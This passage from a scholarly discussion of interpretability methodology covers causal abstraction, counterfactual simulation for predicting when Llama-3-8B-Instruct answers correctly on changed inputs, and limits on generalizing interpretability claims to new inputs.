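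Geiger and colleagues, who want good explanations to predict behavior in new circumstances, concede that if we wanted to explain only one fixed behavior of one network at one time, it would be hard to ask for more than abstraction under translation provides. But they think we almost never want only that, for three reasons:

- We observe a small sample of what a system does, and want to know what it would do in other cases.
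- We want to predict how it will behave after further training.
- Most tasks are open-ended. No benchmark for summarizing text or detecting toxic language contains every instance of the task, and often nobody can define the task exactly.

An algorithm can support such predictions only if the system represents new inputs in terms of the algorithm's existing variables. For example, when a network that runs the equality circuit receives a pair of arrows, the circuit predicts its answer correctly only if the arrows give the part matched with B₂ the right value. If they don't, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that this part stood, at best, for sameness within some limited domain. A map that works like a lookup table gives us no reason to expect a correct prediction, because its entries for the old inputs have no bearing on the arrows.

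They also give a reason to favor simple algorithms: the principles that let people describe a task briefly may be the ones an effective learner uses to solve it. They cite evidence that some networks start to generalize as an algorithm gradually replaces memorized answers. An algorithm's simplicity is therefore some evidence that a network uses it if the network has learned to generalize, but little evidence if the network may have memorized its training data.

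The three reasons don't all bear equally on whether a description is correct. A claim about new inputs is false if the network, with the same weights, handles those inputs differently. Further training changes the weights, so a description that is accurate now could be useless afterwards. Predicting what training will do also requires knowledge of how the network learns, which a causal model of its current computation doesn't contain. Geiger and colleagues can accept this, since they separate explaining from implementing.

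### Predicting when a language model will be right

There is some evidence that causal variables do help with new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different currency symbol in a question about prices. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

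1. Use distributed alignment search on familiar inputs to find the part of the network that holds a key variable. In indirect object identification, this is whether the answer is the first or the second name.
2. Run the network on the new input, and copy that part's value into runs on several familiar inputs that the network answers correctly.
3. Measure how reliably the high-level model predicts the resulting answers. The more reliable it is, the more likely the network is to have answered the new input correctly.

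The reasoning is that a network that still computes the variable properly is probably still using the method that worked before. Huang and colleagues compared this predictor with the network's own confidence and with a probe they trained to predict correctness from activations at the end of the prompt. The table shows five of their ten settings. Each figure is the chance that a predictor ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Where they tried several versions of a predictor, the table gives the best result.

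| Task | Change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Whether a price is within a range | currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recalling facts | examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice questions | distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction | greater length | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

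Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten settings, and on average it scored 13.84 percent higher than earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller on familiar inputs, and in the price task the probe outscored it, 0.96 to 0.91. The probe's score fell to 0.63 when the currency changed, which suggests it had relied on features that happened to go with correct answers.

Huang and colleagues also compared interchange-intervention accuracy with the ability to predict correctness. The two rose together at first, but the relation disappeared as accuracy approached 100 percent. Some parts of early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly on changed inputs, probably because the network computes these values easily whether or not it then answers correctly. If two candidate locations for a variable are equally accurate, Huang and colleagues recommend the one that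 predicts correctness better.

These results are good evidence that variables found by causal analysis remain informative when the inputs change. But the method has to run the network on each new input before predicting anything, so the results don't show that someone could rely on the high-level model alone. Huang and colleagues took their high-level models from earlier work and did not test rival algorithms. They used only linear maps, and for the multiple-choice questions they knew little about the mechanism beyond the questions' shared format.

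### What a record of correct inferences leaves out

For an inferentialist, a conclusion about a new input is a further inference from the model and needs its own justification. Past successes alone can't justify it, because a rival model that makes the opposite prediction may have had the same successes. In the equal-inputs example, a user could draw thousands of correct conclusions from the chain that starts at x₂ and still be wrong about (1, 0).

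In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) set a similar limit. If changing certain activations makes a language model refuse requests, researchers may say that the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not yet that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that it will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Joshi and colleagues judged that about half of 186 claims sampled from 50 papers could be read as stronger than the evidence.

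Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a practice task is informative about the real task only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the practice task but fail on the real one. This is a convincing answer to a pragmatist who might object that only success on useful tasks matters, because the pragmatist also wants that success to continue.

When researchers know of a rival model, the easiest remedy is to find inputs on which its predictions differ from those of their own model, and test the network on them. Running two small algorithms on many possible inputs takes almost no compute, and in the equal-inputs case a single trial of (1, 0) is enough to decide between the two models. If the data contain no input that separates the models, researchers can often write one, as with the sentence about the key and the doors.

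When there may be rival models that no one has identified, extending a claim to new inputs requires a reason to think they resemble the tested inputs in the respects that matter. Joshi and colleagues recommend the theory of transportability, which concerns when a causal effect measured in one population will hold in another. Researchers who study networks have an advantage over those who study patients because a trained network has the same weights for every input, but different inputs can activate different parts of the network. A user therefore needs evidence that parts that had no effect during the tests will not have one on the new inputs. Huang and colleagues' method provides some of this evidence for individual inputs by checking whether the key variables still work on each one.

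If several models remain after these checks, a user can rely on the conclusions they share. Under both descriptions of the equal-inputs network, it outputs 1 on (1, 1), and overwriting x₃ with 0 changes the output to 0. The descriptions make different predictions for (1, 0), so someone who can't test that input should make no prediction about it. An inferentialist can accept this policy without deciding which model is true, and a realist can follow it too but will still want to know which input determines the output.
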